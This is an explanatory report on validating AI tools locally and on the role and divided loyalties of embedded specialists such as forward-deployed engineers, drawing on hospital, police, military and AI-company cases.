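A hospital would have to check about 300,000 notes and find no severe errors before it could be 95% confident that the rate is as low as advertised. At five minutes a note, that is more than 12 years of full-time work. But if it found one severe error in 500 notes, it would have good reason to doubt the advertised rate, because at that rate the chance of finding any is only 0.5%. The hospital and Pieces would first have to agree on what "severe" means.

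The Texas attorney general investigated and alleged that the hallucination rate Pieces had published was probably inaccurate and that publishing it might have broken the state's law on deceptive trade practices. Pieces settled in September 2024, so no court decided whether the figure was accurate. The company told The HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed it had stated the rate accurately.

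Rangel (2024) explains in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* that the settlement bars Pieces from making unsubstantiated claims about accuracy. Pieces must also clearly disclose its performance measures in its marketing and tell customers about any harms or misuses of its products that it knows of or could reasonably discover. McDermott Will & Emery's *Texas AG's Landmark AI Settlement* notes that Pieces paid no penalty and can hire an independent auditor instead of disclosing its methods. The terms last five years, though the state can end them early.

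The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, brought a case against Workado, which had advertised that its software could tell human writing from AI writing with 98% accuracy. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the underlying model was trained to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing text. The model was right only about 53% of the time on non-academic AI-generated text.

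The FTC voted 3–0 to approve a final order requiring Workado to have reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work, keep that evidence and describe it on its website.

A customer could have found this problem in an afternoon by submitting 20 marketing texts written by AI. A detector right 98% of the time would almost certainly classify at least 17 correctly, while one right 53% of the time would have about a 0.3% chance of doing so. A customer needs fewer test cases to expose a large exaggeration than a small one.

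### A minimal local validation

Suppose a hospital is considering the head-scan tool from earlier examples. The vendor claims the tool flags 90% of bleeds, and the hospital would not want it if the true figure were 80%. The hospital should write down its pass mark before testing the tool, so that nobody can lower it after seeing the results.

First, staff choose the sample. Because bleeds are rare, it is quicker to randomly select 100 recent bleeds and 100 clean scans from the hospital's records than to work through thousands of consecutive scans. This gives separate figures for missed bleeds and false alarms, which the hospital can combine with its own rate of bleeds. Staff must not choose only bleeds that the tool has flagged, because that would hide its misses. They should also include bleeds that radiologists first overlooked and found later, or the sample will contain too many easy cases.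 The sample should exclude scans that the vendor used to train or tune the tool.

Next, they establish the right answer for each scan. Two radiologists read it without seeing the tool's output, using a written definition of a bleed, and a third settles disagreements. A hospital that takes the answers from its records instead should check some by hand. Dutta and colleagues reviewed 35 patients' records to confirm that their software was identifying sepsis correctly.

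The hospital then sets the threshold according to how many alerts its staff can handle. It should do this on a separate set of scans, because a threshold chosen to suit the test scans will make the tool look better than it is.

Staff also compare results for different groups, such as elderly patients or scans from an older machine. These comparisons often need more cases than people expect. If the tool flags 18 of 20 bleeds in elderly patients, its true detection rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. Staff do better to choose two or three important groups in advance and collect extra cases from each.

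Finally, the hospital repeats the test after every update. It can reuse the scans and their answers, as long as the vendor has not trained the new version on them. Staff should check both the total score and which scans the old version got right but the new one gets wrong. The hospital should also add recent scans occasionally, because its patients and equipment change. Dutta and colleagues calculated the sepsis model's performance every week and found no decline over nearly six months.

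If the tool passes a test on stored scans, running it silently for a few weeks can reveal faults that the test would miss, such as scans that never reach the tool.

### How many cases are enough

With 100 bleeds, a tool that flags 90% of them on average will rarely flag exactly 90, so the pass mark has to lie between 80 and 90. The table gives the chance of a wrong verdict with different numbers of cases:

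| Bleeds tested | Pass mark | A 90% tool fails | An 80% tool passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43 | 12% | 19% |
| 100 | 85 | 4% | 13% |
| 200 | 171 | 2% | 3% |

A standard approximation gives the number of cases n that keeps both risks at about 5%:

n = (1.645 × (√(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.8 × 0.2)) / 0.1)² ≈ 133.

The 1.645 comes from the bell curve and corresponds to a 5% risk. The 0.1 at the end is the gap between 90% and 80%. Because the formula squares this gap, smaller gaps need far more cases. Telling 90% from 88% would take about 2,600 bleeds. A single hospital can therefore find out whether a tool is much worse than advertised, but usually not which of two good tools is slightly better.

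Most of the work in such a test is reading the scans. If two radiologists each spend ten minutes on each of 200 scans, they spend about 67 hours in total, not counting the time needed to collect the scans and run the tool. A large hospital that buys a few such tools can manage this fairly easily, but it is a heavy burden for a small hospital with one radiologist and a dozen tools.

### What small operators can do

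Small operators may also have too few cases to test a system quickly. Mass General Brigham includes two critical access hospitals, which are small, mostly remote hospitals with fewer than 25 beds. Together, they had 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months. Either hospital alone would have needed most of a year to collect 100, whatever its budget, and the vendor might have updated the model by then.

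Small hospitals could pool their cases through a shared testing service. Twenty hospitals that each contributed ten bleeds would have 200, enough to tell a tool that detects 90% of bleeds from one that detects 80%, with little risk of error. They would also share the cost of reading the scans. An assurance laboratory, an independent organisation that tests products for many buyers, could build samples large enough to compare a tool's performance across groups of patients.

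But a pooled result is an average, and it may not hold at a particular hospital, since the sepsis studies found large differences between hospitals. Local training adds to the problem because each hospital that trains the second version of Epic's sepsis model on its own records ends up with a slightly different model. An outside laboratory could not test a hospital's model unless the hospital gave it access, but it could still establish whether the product works at all, for which patients, and how much results vary between hospitals.

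A small hospital could then limit its own work to what the laboratory can't do. It could run the tool silently for a few weeks to count the alerts and set its threshold, and check 20 or 30 cases for gross failures. Such a small check would not detect a fall from 90% to 80%, but it would probably reveal that a tool could not read the hospital's scans or had been trained on the wrong kind of material, as with Workado.

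The laboratory also needs funding. If developers pay, they may prefer laboratories that are easy to satisfy. If hospitals pay instead, each has a reason to wait for another to commission the test and then read the results for free. Public funding would avoid both problems, as would a purchasing group that charged all its members, whether or not they bought the tool.

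## Workplace studies of embedded specialists and go-betweens

Someone has to watch staff work to learn what they do with a tool on a busy shift, because a test on stored cases only shows how often the tool is wrong. Suppose an engineer from the vendor of the head-scan tool spends a week in the radiology department. She notices that the night staff use a different patient list, which doesn't show the tool's flags. A local validation would not have revealed this, because the tool reads the scans correctly. The engineer can add the flags to the second list and ask the vendor whether other hospitals have the same gap.

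An embedded specialist can therefore watch the work, find the limits that matter there, change the system and report failures to the developer, none of which a document written for all customers can do. This is expensive, because an engineer can work in only one department at a time.

### From Palantir to the AI companies

Palantir, a US company that sells data-analysis software to governments and large firms, created the role of forward-deployed engineer in the mid-2000s. According to LinkUp's *Inside the AI Revolution*, Palantir wanted engineers inside clients that were hard to serve. These engineers both sold and developed the software. According to the financial magazine Barron's, their work helped customers use the products better and showed Palantir which features it could add to the software it sold to everyone.

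AI companies revived the role of forward deployed engineer because a general-purpose model does not come connected to a customer's databases or fitted to its procedures. A consultant says in ITPro's *Forward deployed engineers are big tech’s latest gambit to drive AI adoption* that the engineers typically come in small teams for a fixed period and write code that the customer will use in its daily operations. The job title has spread without an agreed definition, and LeadDev reports that Palantir considers most copies of its approach "a half measure".

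*The new hot job in AI* (Albergotti, 2025) notes that the demand for embedded engineers can be read as a sign that general-purpose models are not yet reliable enough to do important work on their own. If the models improve, customers may be left maintaining custom software they no longer need.

### How many there are

Barron's estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 800 forward-deployed engineers in mid-November 2026, most of them hired within the previous year. Neither company publishes a figure. The magazine used LinkedIn data and the two companies' recent acquisitions of firms that specialise in such engineers. OpenAI declined to discuss the estimate and Anthropic did not respond. This method misses engineers who have no LinkedIn profile or use another title, and it may include people from the acquired firms who do other work.

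According to TechRadar's *Thousands of specialized engineers deployed by AWS, Anthropic*, Lightcast, a firm that analyses job advertisements, found about 200 for forward-deployed engineers in the United States in 2023, a similar number in 2024, about 1,200 in 2025 and 7,300 in the first nine months of 2026. But IT Brew's *Will 2026 be the year of the forward-deployed engineer?* (2025) cited Lightcast data in which the number quintupled in 2024. Lightcast may have changed which job titles it counts.

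Fortune (2026) cites Lightcast data showing that job advertisements grew by more than 1,000% between the first eight months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. That fits the yearly counts only if at least 45% of the 2025 advertisements appeared in the last four months of the year. LinkUp, which includes a wider range of titles, counted a rise from about 300 to over 5,000 in a year. The sources all show rapid growth in 2026, but advertisement counts don't show how many engineers are employed, because an employer may post the same job several times or hire several people through one advertisement.

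Several large companies have also set up businesses or divisions for this work:

| Company | Unit | Announced funding |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Deployment Company, a separate firm that OpenAI controls | More than $4 billion, from 19 investors |
| Anthropic | Ode, a separate firm with outside investors | $1.5 billion |
| Microsoft | Microsoft Frontier Company, an internal division | $2.5 billion |
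| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | An internal division | $1 billion |

The funding figures come from company announcements reported by Barron's and ITPro, and do not show how many engineers are with customers. OpenAI (2026) launched its unit in May by agreeing to buy Tomoro, a firm that already employed such engineers. A second purchase brought the total to "hundreds", according to Axios's *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026). Microsoft's figure of 6,000 experts is a planned number.

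Many of these engineers will work for consultancies rather than for the developer or the operator. Deloitte, Accenture and KPMG were three of the four biggest job advertisers in Lightcast's data. Anthropic has committed $100 million to train 10,000 forward-deployed engineers by the end of 2027, starting with staff from Accenture, Bain, Deloitte and McKinsey.

Most accounts of embedded specialists' success come from the companies that sell their services. For example, Microsoft reports that its engineers helped the London Stock Exchange Group build tools that answer finance professionals' complex questions. Independent researchers have studied go-betweens more closely, but mostly with older kinds of AI.

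### Police staff who replaced the predictions

Data scientists in the Dutch national police built the Crime Anticipation System (CAS) to help local police managers decide where to send officers. It predicted where and when burglaries, car thefts and other common crimes were likely in the coming week. Intelligence officers, back-office staff who had previously searched police databases for their colleagues, worked between the data scientists and the managers.

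*In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) reports a 31-month study of these officers, from October 2016 to April 2019. Waardenburg's doctoral thesis, *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (2021), gives a longer account. She spent 565 hours observing an intelligence department of about 15 people at a police station in a large city, and did some of their work herself. She also conducted 33 interviews with intelligence officers, data scientists, managers and police officers.

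At first, the intelligence officers passed on every prediction. CAS displayed them on a map without explanation. To list a week's predictions, an officer had to select 42 four-hour periods for each of four types of crime, or 168 selections in all. The managers found the lists too long and too vague to use.

They also needed to know the reason for a prediction to act on it. One intelligence officer explained that if a prediction came from earlier crimes in an area, patrols might prevent further crimes. If it came from signs that the residents were wealthy, it would make more sense to tell them to improve their locks.

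The intelligence officers therefore asked the data scientists for a tool that would show the reasons for a prediction. One officer said that even the top three variables would help. The data scientists gave them the full list of variables but did not tell them which ones had mattered for a given prediction, and maintained that the calculation was probably beyond human reasoning.

This answer is surprising, because CAS used logistic regression, one of the easier machine-learning methods to take apart. The system divided the country into small squares and, for each square, added up the contributions of 47 variables:

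log-odds of a crime = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₄₇x₄₇.

Each x is a fact about the square, such as the number of burglaries in the last two weeks, and each β is the weight the program has learned for it. Multiplying each weight by the difference between the square's value and the national average gives that variable's contribution. The three variables with the largest contributions would have been the officer's top three. They would not prove what causes burglary, and they would be harder to interpret where several variables rise and fall together. But the barrier Waardenburg calls impassable seems to have been partly organisational. The data scientists worked in another building and met the intelligence officers only about twice a year.

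Feedback did not get through to the developers either. The intelligence officers noticed that burglary victims who had been out all day reported the time of the burglary as a period, such as 8:00 to 18:00. They concluded that CAS counted these burglaries at the start of the period, which would explain why it often predicted burglaries in the morning. When they suggested another method, the data scientists replied that theirs was the "only scientifically proven method". An intelligence officer also reported that CAS was predicting car burglaries in areas closed to cars, and a data scientist answered that the place was a car park.

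The intelligence officers got on better with the managers. After asking managers and patrol officers what they needed, the intelligence officers cut the weekly list from an average of 28 time periods to five and from 56 locations to two. They added details such as outdated locks and, at the managers' request, possible suspects. Adding suspects weakened a safeguard, because the police had kept data on individuals out of CAS to prevent profiling. The data scientists were partly responsible, because they had encouraged the intelligence officers to add local information, including who might commit a predicted crime.

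The intelligence officers eventually stopped relying on the predictions. They had a local IT team build a spreadsheet tool that displayed patterns in past crimes, and used it to form their own judgements. Managers received a single slide of advice with no source given, and never noticed the change. The head of the intelligence department thought managers should not have to bother with which tools his staff used.

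Burglaries in the area had fallen by 47% in a year, the station had won a national award, and the managers attributed the fall largely to the CAS algorithm. But the intelligence officers were already deleting and rewriting its predictions by then, and Waardenburg adds that criminals may have moved to other crimes. The study did not compare the accuracy of the officers' advice with that of CAS, so it is unclear whether replacing the predictions improved policing or made it worse. The practice was probably not unique to one station, since intelligence officers at regional and national meetings also argued for replacing the predictions.

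### The nurses behind Sepsis Watch

A team at Duke University and its hospitals built Sepsis Watch, which estimates emergency patients' risk of sepsis and is unrelated to Epic's model. *Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) describes what it took to introduce the tool. The study lasted two years, according to PS News (2023). An earlier paper, *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018), examines the tool's development through about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation.

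Rapid response nurses, who normally attend to patients whose condition suddenly worsens, became the main users. They told emergency doctors which patients had high risk scores. This upset the usual hierarchy, because nurses were now using a computer's estimate to question doctors' views of their own patients. The nurses had to judge how to raise the subject, using what they knew about the doctors' schedules. Elish and Watkins call this repair work, because a new tool disrupts habits and expectations that someone has to mend before the tool can be useful.

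The nurses could have learned from a manual to report every score above a threshold, but not how to approach a doctor who was handling another emergency. Evaluators can also easily leave out this work. Staff at a second hospital who read only about the software could then install it without assigning any nurses to this role, and see little benefit.

Elish and Watkins found that the nurses' work often went unnoticed and undervalued. Interviews and observation are good for discovering such work, but they cannot measure how many patients it helped. To measure that, a hospital could send the scores directly to doctors on some shifts and through nurses on others. Elish also co-wrote a case study of the tool, *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019), with Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, who built it, so she was not a complete outsider.

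### Engineers beside soldiers

At Duke and in the Dutch police, the developers and users belonged to the same organisation. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice to crises abroad, instead worked with engineers from outside companies to develop its version of the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The system helps soldiers find possible targets in satellite and other images and sends requests to strike them up the chain of command.

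Probasco studied the project for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024). Her team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise in which soldiers and developers worked together on the next version.

During the exercises, the companies' engineers sat beside soldiers and marines, taught them to use the system and noted which features the troops found useful or frustrating. Some of Palantir's engineers also went with the corps on deployments abroad. The developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to match the exercises, so users soon tried each new version.

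In one case, soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed. They consulted the developers, who worked with them to improve it for different conditions. The Dutch intelligence officers had also noticed possible faults, but the soldiers could reach developers who were willing to change the software.

The soldiers' reliance on the system changed too. Some at first dismissed AI as useless for artillery. Later, they used the algorithms but switched them off when they noticed a loss of accuracy, which is close to calibrated reliance. Probasco attributes the change to experience with the system, so it is unclear how much the engineers contributed.

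The corps also used go-betweens from outside both the Army and the main developer. ECS Federal, a defence contractor, recruited software companies for particular tasks and dropped them when necessary. Another company, MORSE Corporation, tested the system continuously. For some tasks, the programme hired two or more vendors to try different approaches. At least 21 companies took part. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the work for the corps, understood artillery, AI and military contracts, and spent much of the exercises putting soldiers who had problems in touch with companies that might solve them.

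Most of Probasco's interviewees had worked on the project and had reasons to speak well of it. She reports that a targeting team of about 20 people matched the performance of one from the Iraq War that had more than 2,000 staff. A fair comparison would also count the engineers and contractors who kept the software working. Some companies worked at a loss or before they had a contract, so a unit that paid only for the software might get worse results.

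This matters more now that other units may adopt the system. CSET's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has made it a programme of record, which gives it a formal place in long-term budgets.

### Technical experts on the operations floor

US Transportation Command moves troops and cargo around the world. During the war with Iran in 2026, it brought data scientists and engineers from its own analysis centre onto the floor of its operations centre, according to *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026). They had previously worked in another building and received requests by email. They worked for the command but built their tools on Palantir's Maven software.

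Military staff brought problems to the experts, who had 24 hours to produce a first version of a tool and then improved it as they received comments. One tool searched incoming State Department cables for news that could affect the command, such as limits on the use of foreign bases or airspace. Another produced a summary of the last day's movements for the commander in about 15 seconds, a job that used to occupy four or five people for hours.

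The account relies on an interview with Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, who set the 24-hour target. He counted roughly 33 apps in the first two weeks and said some prototypes are still in use. These figures measure how fast the team worked, but not how often the tools were wrong.

Errors of omission are a particular concern because someone who reads only a summary cannot see what it leaves out. The command could check the cable tool by having staff read 150 randomly chosen cables that the tool had set aside. If none were important, the command could be 95% confident that no more than about 2% of all the cables set aside were important. The reading would take a few hours, and an expert on the operations floor would be well placed to organise it.

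### Who employs the specialist

None of these studies compared different kinds of specialist at similar sites. They do suggest what each arrangement leaves behind and what it may conceal:

| Specialist's employer | What stays when the specialist leaves | What the operator may not notice |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Software, documentation and whatever staff have learned | Faults that the engineer corrected by hand |
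| Operator | Knowledge of the site, if colleagues share it | That staff have worked around the system or stopped using it |
| Neither | Test results and records, if the operator has copies | That one product failed and another replaced it |

A vendor's engineer can usually reach the developers and get the software changed. AWS says it designs its deployments to leave customers self-sufficient, but this is the company's aim, not an independent finding. Documentation tends to describe the finished system and is less likely to record the settings the engineer tried and rejected or the errors she routinely corrected. She takes that knowledge back to the vendor, which can use it to improve the product for other customers, as Palantir did.

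The operator's own specialist knows the staff and can still answer questions after a project ends. Transportation Command, for example, can call its data scientists back to the operations floor. But a specialist without access to the developers may only be able to work around a fault, not fix it. The Dutch intelligence officers worked around faults in CAS so well that managers had no reason to ask whether it worked, and the data scientists had little reason to improve it. If the officers had left, the managers would still have had CAS, but they would have lost the advice they relied on and thought came from it.

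A go-between from neither organisation can compare products from several vendors and has no product of its own to defend, though a consultancy may have ties to one of the developers. The operator and the developer can easily lose its knowledge when its contract ends, but the operator can keep more of it by requiring copies of the test data and results. Without these records, a contractor that replaces a failing algorithm and doesn't tell users may spare them some trouble but leave them unaware of the conditions that caused the failure, and the replacement may have the same weakness.

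### Separating the system from the repairs

A specialist's fixes to the software improve the system itself and last after the specialist leaves, whereas corrections made by hand, as in the head-scan trial described earlier, improve only the results.

Let s be the share of cases that the system handles correctly on its own, and r the share of its failures that the specialist corrects by hand. The operator sees a success rate of

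s + (1 − s)·r.

Two systems can look equally good while the specialist is there:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without help (s) | 95% | 85% |
| Failures corrected by hand (r) | 40% | 80% |
| Success rate the operator sees | 97% | 97% |
| Failures per 1,000 cases with the specialist | 30 | 30 |
| Failures per 1,000 cases after she leaves | 50 | 150 |

The better the specialist is at catching failures, the less the success rate reflects the system's own performance. An operator can measure that performance separately by keeping a log of repairs that records what failed, who noticed, what the specialist did and whether the correction was permanent. System B's log would show 120 manual corrections per 1,000 cases. Subtracting these from the 970 successes leaves the 850 that the system handled alone.

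The operator can also hold a two-week trial before the specialist leaves, during which she would record failures but not correct them unless someone could be harmed. This would show which problems the staff can spot and solve themselves, while she still has time to teach them or change the software.

Specialists may have reasons not to keep such a log. The Dutch intelligence officers gained a seat at management meetings through their work with CAS, and managers would have learned from a log that the advice no longer came from CAS. Other repairs are hard to record. A nurse who waits for a calm moment to mention a risk score is unlikely to report that as a software fault. But the hospital could record how many hours its nurses spend on the tool, so that another hospital would know how much staff time to plan for.

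## Whom embedded specialists serve: contracts, rules and disputes

A specialist's records and reports depend partly on who pays her and who can dismiss her. A vendor's engineer may have to both sell a tool and warn about it, or help a customer while checking that the customer follows the vendor's rules. A liaison may learn things from one organisation that the other would like to know. Some people hold posts in both organisations at once. Loyalties can be divided even when everyone is honest, because someone who serves two parties cannot always do what both want.

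### Selling and warning

Some of the most useful things a vendor's engineer can tell a customer are bad for her employer's revenue. She might say that a tool is wrong for the job, or that the customer's staff could now run it without her.

Little is public about how AI companies pay their forward-deployed engineers. The technology consultancy Gartner wrote that true forward-deployed engineers "are measured on actual business impact and production stability", according to IT Brew's *Most enterprises will abandon vendor FDE-built AI by 2028*. Gartner was describing good practice, not surveying employment contracts. A vendor could measure "business impact" in several ways, such as by the number of users, which rewards adoption, or by the errors a customer avoids, which also rewards engineers for warning about the system's limits.

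Many of these engineers probably own shares in their employer. *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), a government ethics opinion from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, describes restricted stock units as standard pay in the technology sector. These are promises of shares, delivered in instalments and usually only while the employee stays with the company. But one customer hardly affects the value of those shares. If a contract adds $10 million to the value of a company worth $1 trillion, an engineer with $300,000 in shares gains $3. A bonus for usage at her own site, or a manager who judges her by renewals, would influence her far more. An operator that wants to understand her incentives should therefore ask about her targets first.

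In 2026, Gartner forecast that by 2028, 70% of enterprises will abandon AI agents built by vendors' engineers. IT-Online reports that Gartner attributed this to soaring costs and customers' inability to develop the systems further on their own. Neither article on the forecast explains how Gartner arrived at the figure, and Gartner earns money by advising firms on such purchases.

The same problems could also cause lock-in, where a customer stays with a supplier because leaving would cost too much. Suppose a bank pays $1 million a year for an agent that a vendor's engineers built, and a rival offers the same service for $700,000. If nobody at the bank knows how the agent connects to its databases, rebuilding the connections might cost $900,000, which the bank would take three years to recover. If good documentation cut the rebuild to $300,000, the bank would recover the cost in one year. The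 vendor therefore benefits from gaps in the documentation, even if its engineers did not leave them on purpose.

Vendors can reply that they lose renewals when customers are disappointed with a tool. That risk gives their engineers a reason to fix the tool's faults, but not to make themselves unnecessary. Gartner recommends hiring them for problems that need deep knowledge of the product, but warns that some firms sell ordinary consulting under the same name at a higher price.

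Gartner also expects that, through 2028, fewer than 20% of engagements will turn a need shared by many customers into a feature of the vendor's main product. If so, most of what embedded engineers learn about a tool's limits will help only the customer they are working for. Palantir's early engineers were valuable to the company because they brought such knowledge back.

### Helping and policing

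On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply AI models for classified work at the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

Under OpenAI's agreement with the department, forward-deployed engineers with security clearances help the government, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI is confident that the department cannot use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and says its personnel will be in the loop "for additional assurance". It presents its staff as both help for the customer and a check on it, but does not specify whether the same people do both jobs.

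Whether they can act as a check depends on what they may see, report and stop.

| Question | What OpenAI has published | What that leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What can its staff see? | OpenAI can verify independently that nobody crosses its limits, partly by running classifiers, which are programs that flag forbidden requests | Whether staff read requests and answers, and how many |
| Whom can they tell? | Cleared researchers are "in the loop" | Who at OpenAI may hear about a suspected breach |
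| What can they stop? | OpenAI controls the safeguards and can end the contract if the government violates it | Whether an engineer can suspend a single use |

Secrecy makes reporting harder because people with a US security clearance may share classified information only with others who have a clearance and need the information for their work. An engineer who suspected a breach could not simply describe it to an uncleared manager or board member. OpenAI could solve this by choosing a cleared executive and a cleared lawyer to receive such reports, but its published account does not mention doing so.

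An engineer might also find it hard to recognise a breach. The published excerpts allow "all lawful purposes", but they bar the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and they bar intentional domestic surveillance. An engineer might see the model summarise Americans' travel records without knowing why they were collected or whether a lawyer had approved it.

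The chance of detecting misuse also depends on how common it is. Suppose staff read a random 1% of requests and recognise every forbidden one they read. They would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of 300 forbidden requests, but only about a 10% chance if there were ten. They would therefore be more likely to detect a surveillance programme than a few forbidden decisions about weapons. Classifiers can check every request, but they may miss kinds of misuse that their designers did not anticipate.

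The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* objects that the public must take all this on trust because neither side has released the full contract. The department has over 2 million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian staff, and OpenAI has not explained how its experts could oversee them. The article also cites a CNBC report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the department uses the contract. A former Pentagon official doubted that even a one-star general could report serious misuse without risking his post. Some of the critics have their own interests in the dispute. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, and Brad Carson, a former Army under secretary who told The Intercept he distrusts the contract's wording, co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly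 funds.

OpenAI replies that its staff are only one of several protections. It says the models run in the cloud, not on weapons or other devices, and that the company keeps control of the safeguards. It also says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws as they stand today, so a later change in the law would not loosen its terms. On 2 March, it announced an additional clause against tracking Americans with commercially purchased data, and said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement.

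If the full contract matches the excerpts, these protections matter more than an engineer's presence. But they do little to help an engineer who notices a doubtful use, because OpenAI is unlikely to end a major contract over one ambiguous request. She needs a smaller step, such as a right to suspend that use while lawyers examine it.

Policing may also make her less useful as a helper, because users who think she reports on them may stop showing her their work, including the model's failures. OpenAI could split the two jobs, with engineers helping users and researchers reviewing the records, but the researchers would then know less about what users were trying to do.

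### Confidences at a routine check-in

A liaison faces a similar problem with less formal information. In *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, Albergotti (2026) traces a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon partly to one conversation. Anthropic's model Claude reached classified users through Amazon's cloud and Palantir's software. It appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the American seizure of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in early January 2026, although Albergotti writes that it played no meaningful role in the raid.

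At a regular check-in between Palantir and Anthropic soon after the raid, an Anthropic official discussed the operation with a senior Palantir executive, who got the impression that Anthropic disapproved of the use of its technology. According to a senior defence official, the executive was alarmed that Anthropic might resist such uses and reported the conversation to the Pentagon.

Anthropic called this account "false". Its spokesman said the company had not discussed the matter with industry partners or expressed concerns to them, apart from "routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

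The public evidence does not show who is right. The report of what Palantir passed on comes from an official on one side of the dispute, and Anthropic had its own reasons to deny it. Several people briefed on the matter told Albergotti that the conversation led to a rupture. But Anthropic had also refused to sign a contract allowing all lawful uses, because it wanted exceptions for certain kinds of surveillance and autonomous weapons. The two sides might have fallen out over that even without any check-in. The Intercept reports that President Trump later ordered the government to phase out Anthropic's tools within six months.

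If Albergotti's account is correct, the Palantir executive had a defensible reason to speak up. Military planners worried that they might rely on a company like Palantir and discover during an operation that they could no longer use part of its software. A supplier's possible withdrawal is a limit an operator needs to know about. But the executive passed on an impression of what someone else thought before Anthropic had a chance to correct it.

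Such an episode can make people less candid even if it never happened, because they react to what they believe happened. Suppose a developer's liaison wants to ask how a model performed in a sensitive operation. The answer might help fix a fault, which is worth 10 points to the developer, while keeping the customer is worth 5,000. The question is worth asking only if the chance of losing the customer over it is below 1 in 500. A liaison who had put that chance at 1 in 10,000 might put it at 1 in 100 after reading about the check-in, and decide not to ask. The operator would then be left with a fault that the developer could have repaired.

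Albergotti compares AI companies with the maker of a fighter jet, who may warn the military that the plane becomes unreliable above a certain G force but does not ask for a guarantee that no pilot will exceed it. Following this comparison, AI companies could separate statements about what a system can do from objections to how the customer uses it. Engineers could discuss performance at check-ins and share the minutes with the customer. An executive with the authority to make objections could send them directly to the customer in writing.

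This would prevent some misunderstandings, but the two kinds of statement overlap when the model is general-purpose. For example, "The model is not reliable enough to help choose targets" is both a technical warning and an argument against a use. If a customer treats every such warning as disloyalty, it will soon receive fewer warnings.

Developers can also talk to the customer directly. OpenAI says the department plans a working group with leaders from AI companies, cloud providers and the department's own policy and operations staff. The group could let developers give their views without relying on another contractor, but they may not want to describe their models' faults in front of competitors.

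### Two offices at once

The US Army Reserve's Detachment 201 lets technology executives hold a military post while keeping their civilian careers. In June 2025, the Army commissioned four of them as lieutenant colonels: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI. Palantir, Meta and OpenAI all do business with the Pentagon. *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow* (Stan, 2026) reports that three more executives followed in June 2026, including Cloudflare's chief technology officer. The officers advise senior Army leaders part-time. They must serve at least 120 hours a year, or about three working weeks, and can do so remotely, according to El País' *Destacamento 201, la unidad del Ejército de EE UU*.

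In July 2025, the Democracy Defenders Fund, a political action committee, asked the department's inspector general to investigate the appointments. According to MeriTalk, the group said this amounted to "handing the henhouse keys over to the fox". It warned that the executives might favour their own companies or use non-public government information to help those companies.

At the launch, an Army spokesman promised "firewalls" and said that the work would not revolve around large purchases, as Breaking Defense's *Palantir, Meta, OpenAI execs to commission into Army reserve, form ‘Detachment 201’* (2025) reports. He also said there was "plenty of precedent" for bringing in outside talent, though mostly in wartime. A year later, the Army gave more detail in DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026). The officers must:

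- recuse themselves from any matter that affects their financial interests
- file a confidential financial disclosure
- take ethics training every year
- submit each task to a legal review.

They may not take part in selecting vendors.

These rules suit decisions about a particular contract, where a lawyer can see which companies stand to gain, but they are harder to apply to general advice. For example, the first four officers helped the Army develop a plan to place software developers in operational units. This may be good advice, and nobody has shown that it was self-interested. But Palantir has worked in a similar way for two decades, and wider use of the practice could benefit companies that already know how to do it.

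Strict recusal avoids the conflict of interest, but it also deprives the Army of the advice on AI that Sankar is best placed to offer. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said that Sankar could not deal with AI programmes in his reserve role, but had been very helpful on talent management. The ban on selecting vendors doesn't address inside information, since an executive who learns about the Army's plans will still know them after returning to work.

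Some soldiers and veterans objected to the rank itself, which usually takes 15 to 20 years to earn. Shannon Szukala, a security analyst and Iraq veteran quoted in El País, thought that making the executives officers instead of technical advisers had serious implications for the Army's ethical integrity. Miller defended the uniform, saying that units respond differently to someone who wears it. If he is right, the rank makes the officers more useful but also increases any influence they might misuse.

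It is hard to judge how the arrangement has worked. The Army says the first group "influenced key initiatives" on munitions supply chains, autonomous systems and drone defence, but has given few details. The financial disclosures are confidential, but the Army could publish how many tasks its lawyers changed or rejected. That would show whether the review had any effect without revealing anyone's finances.

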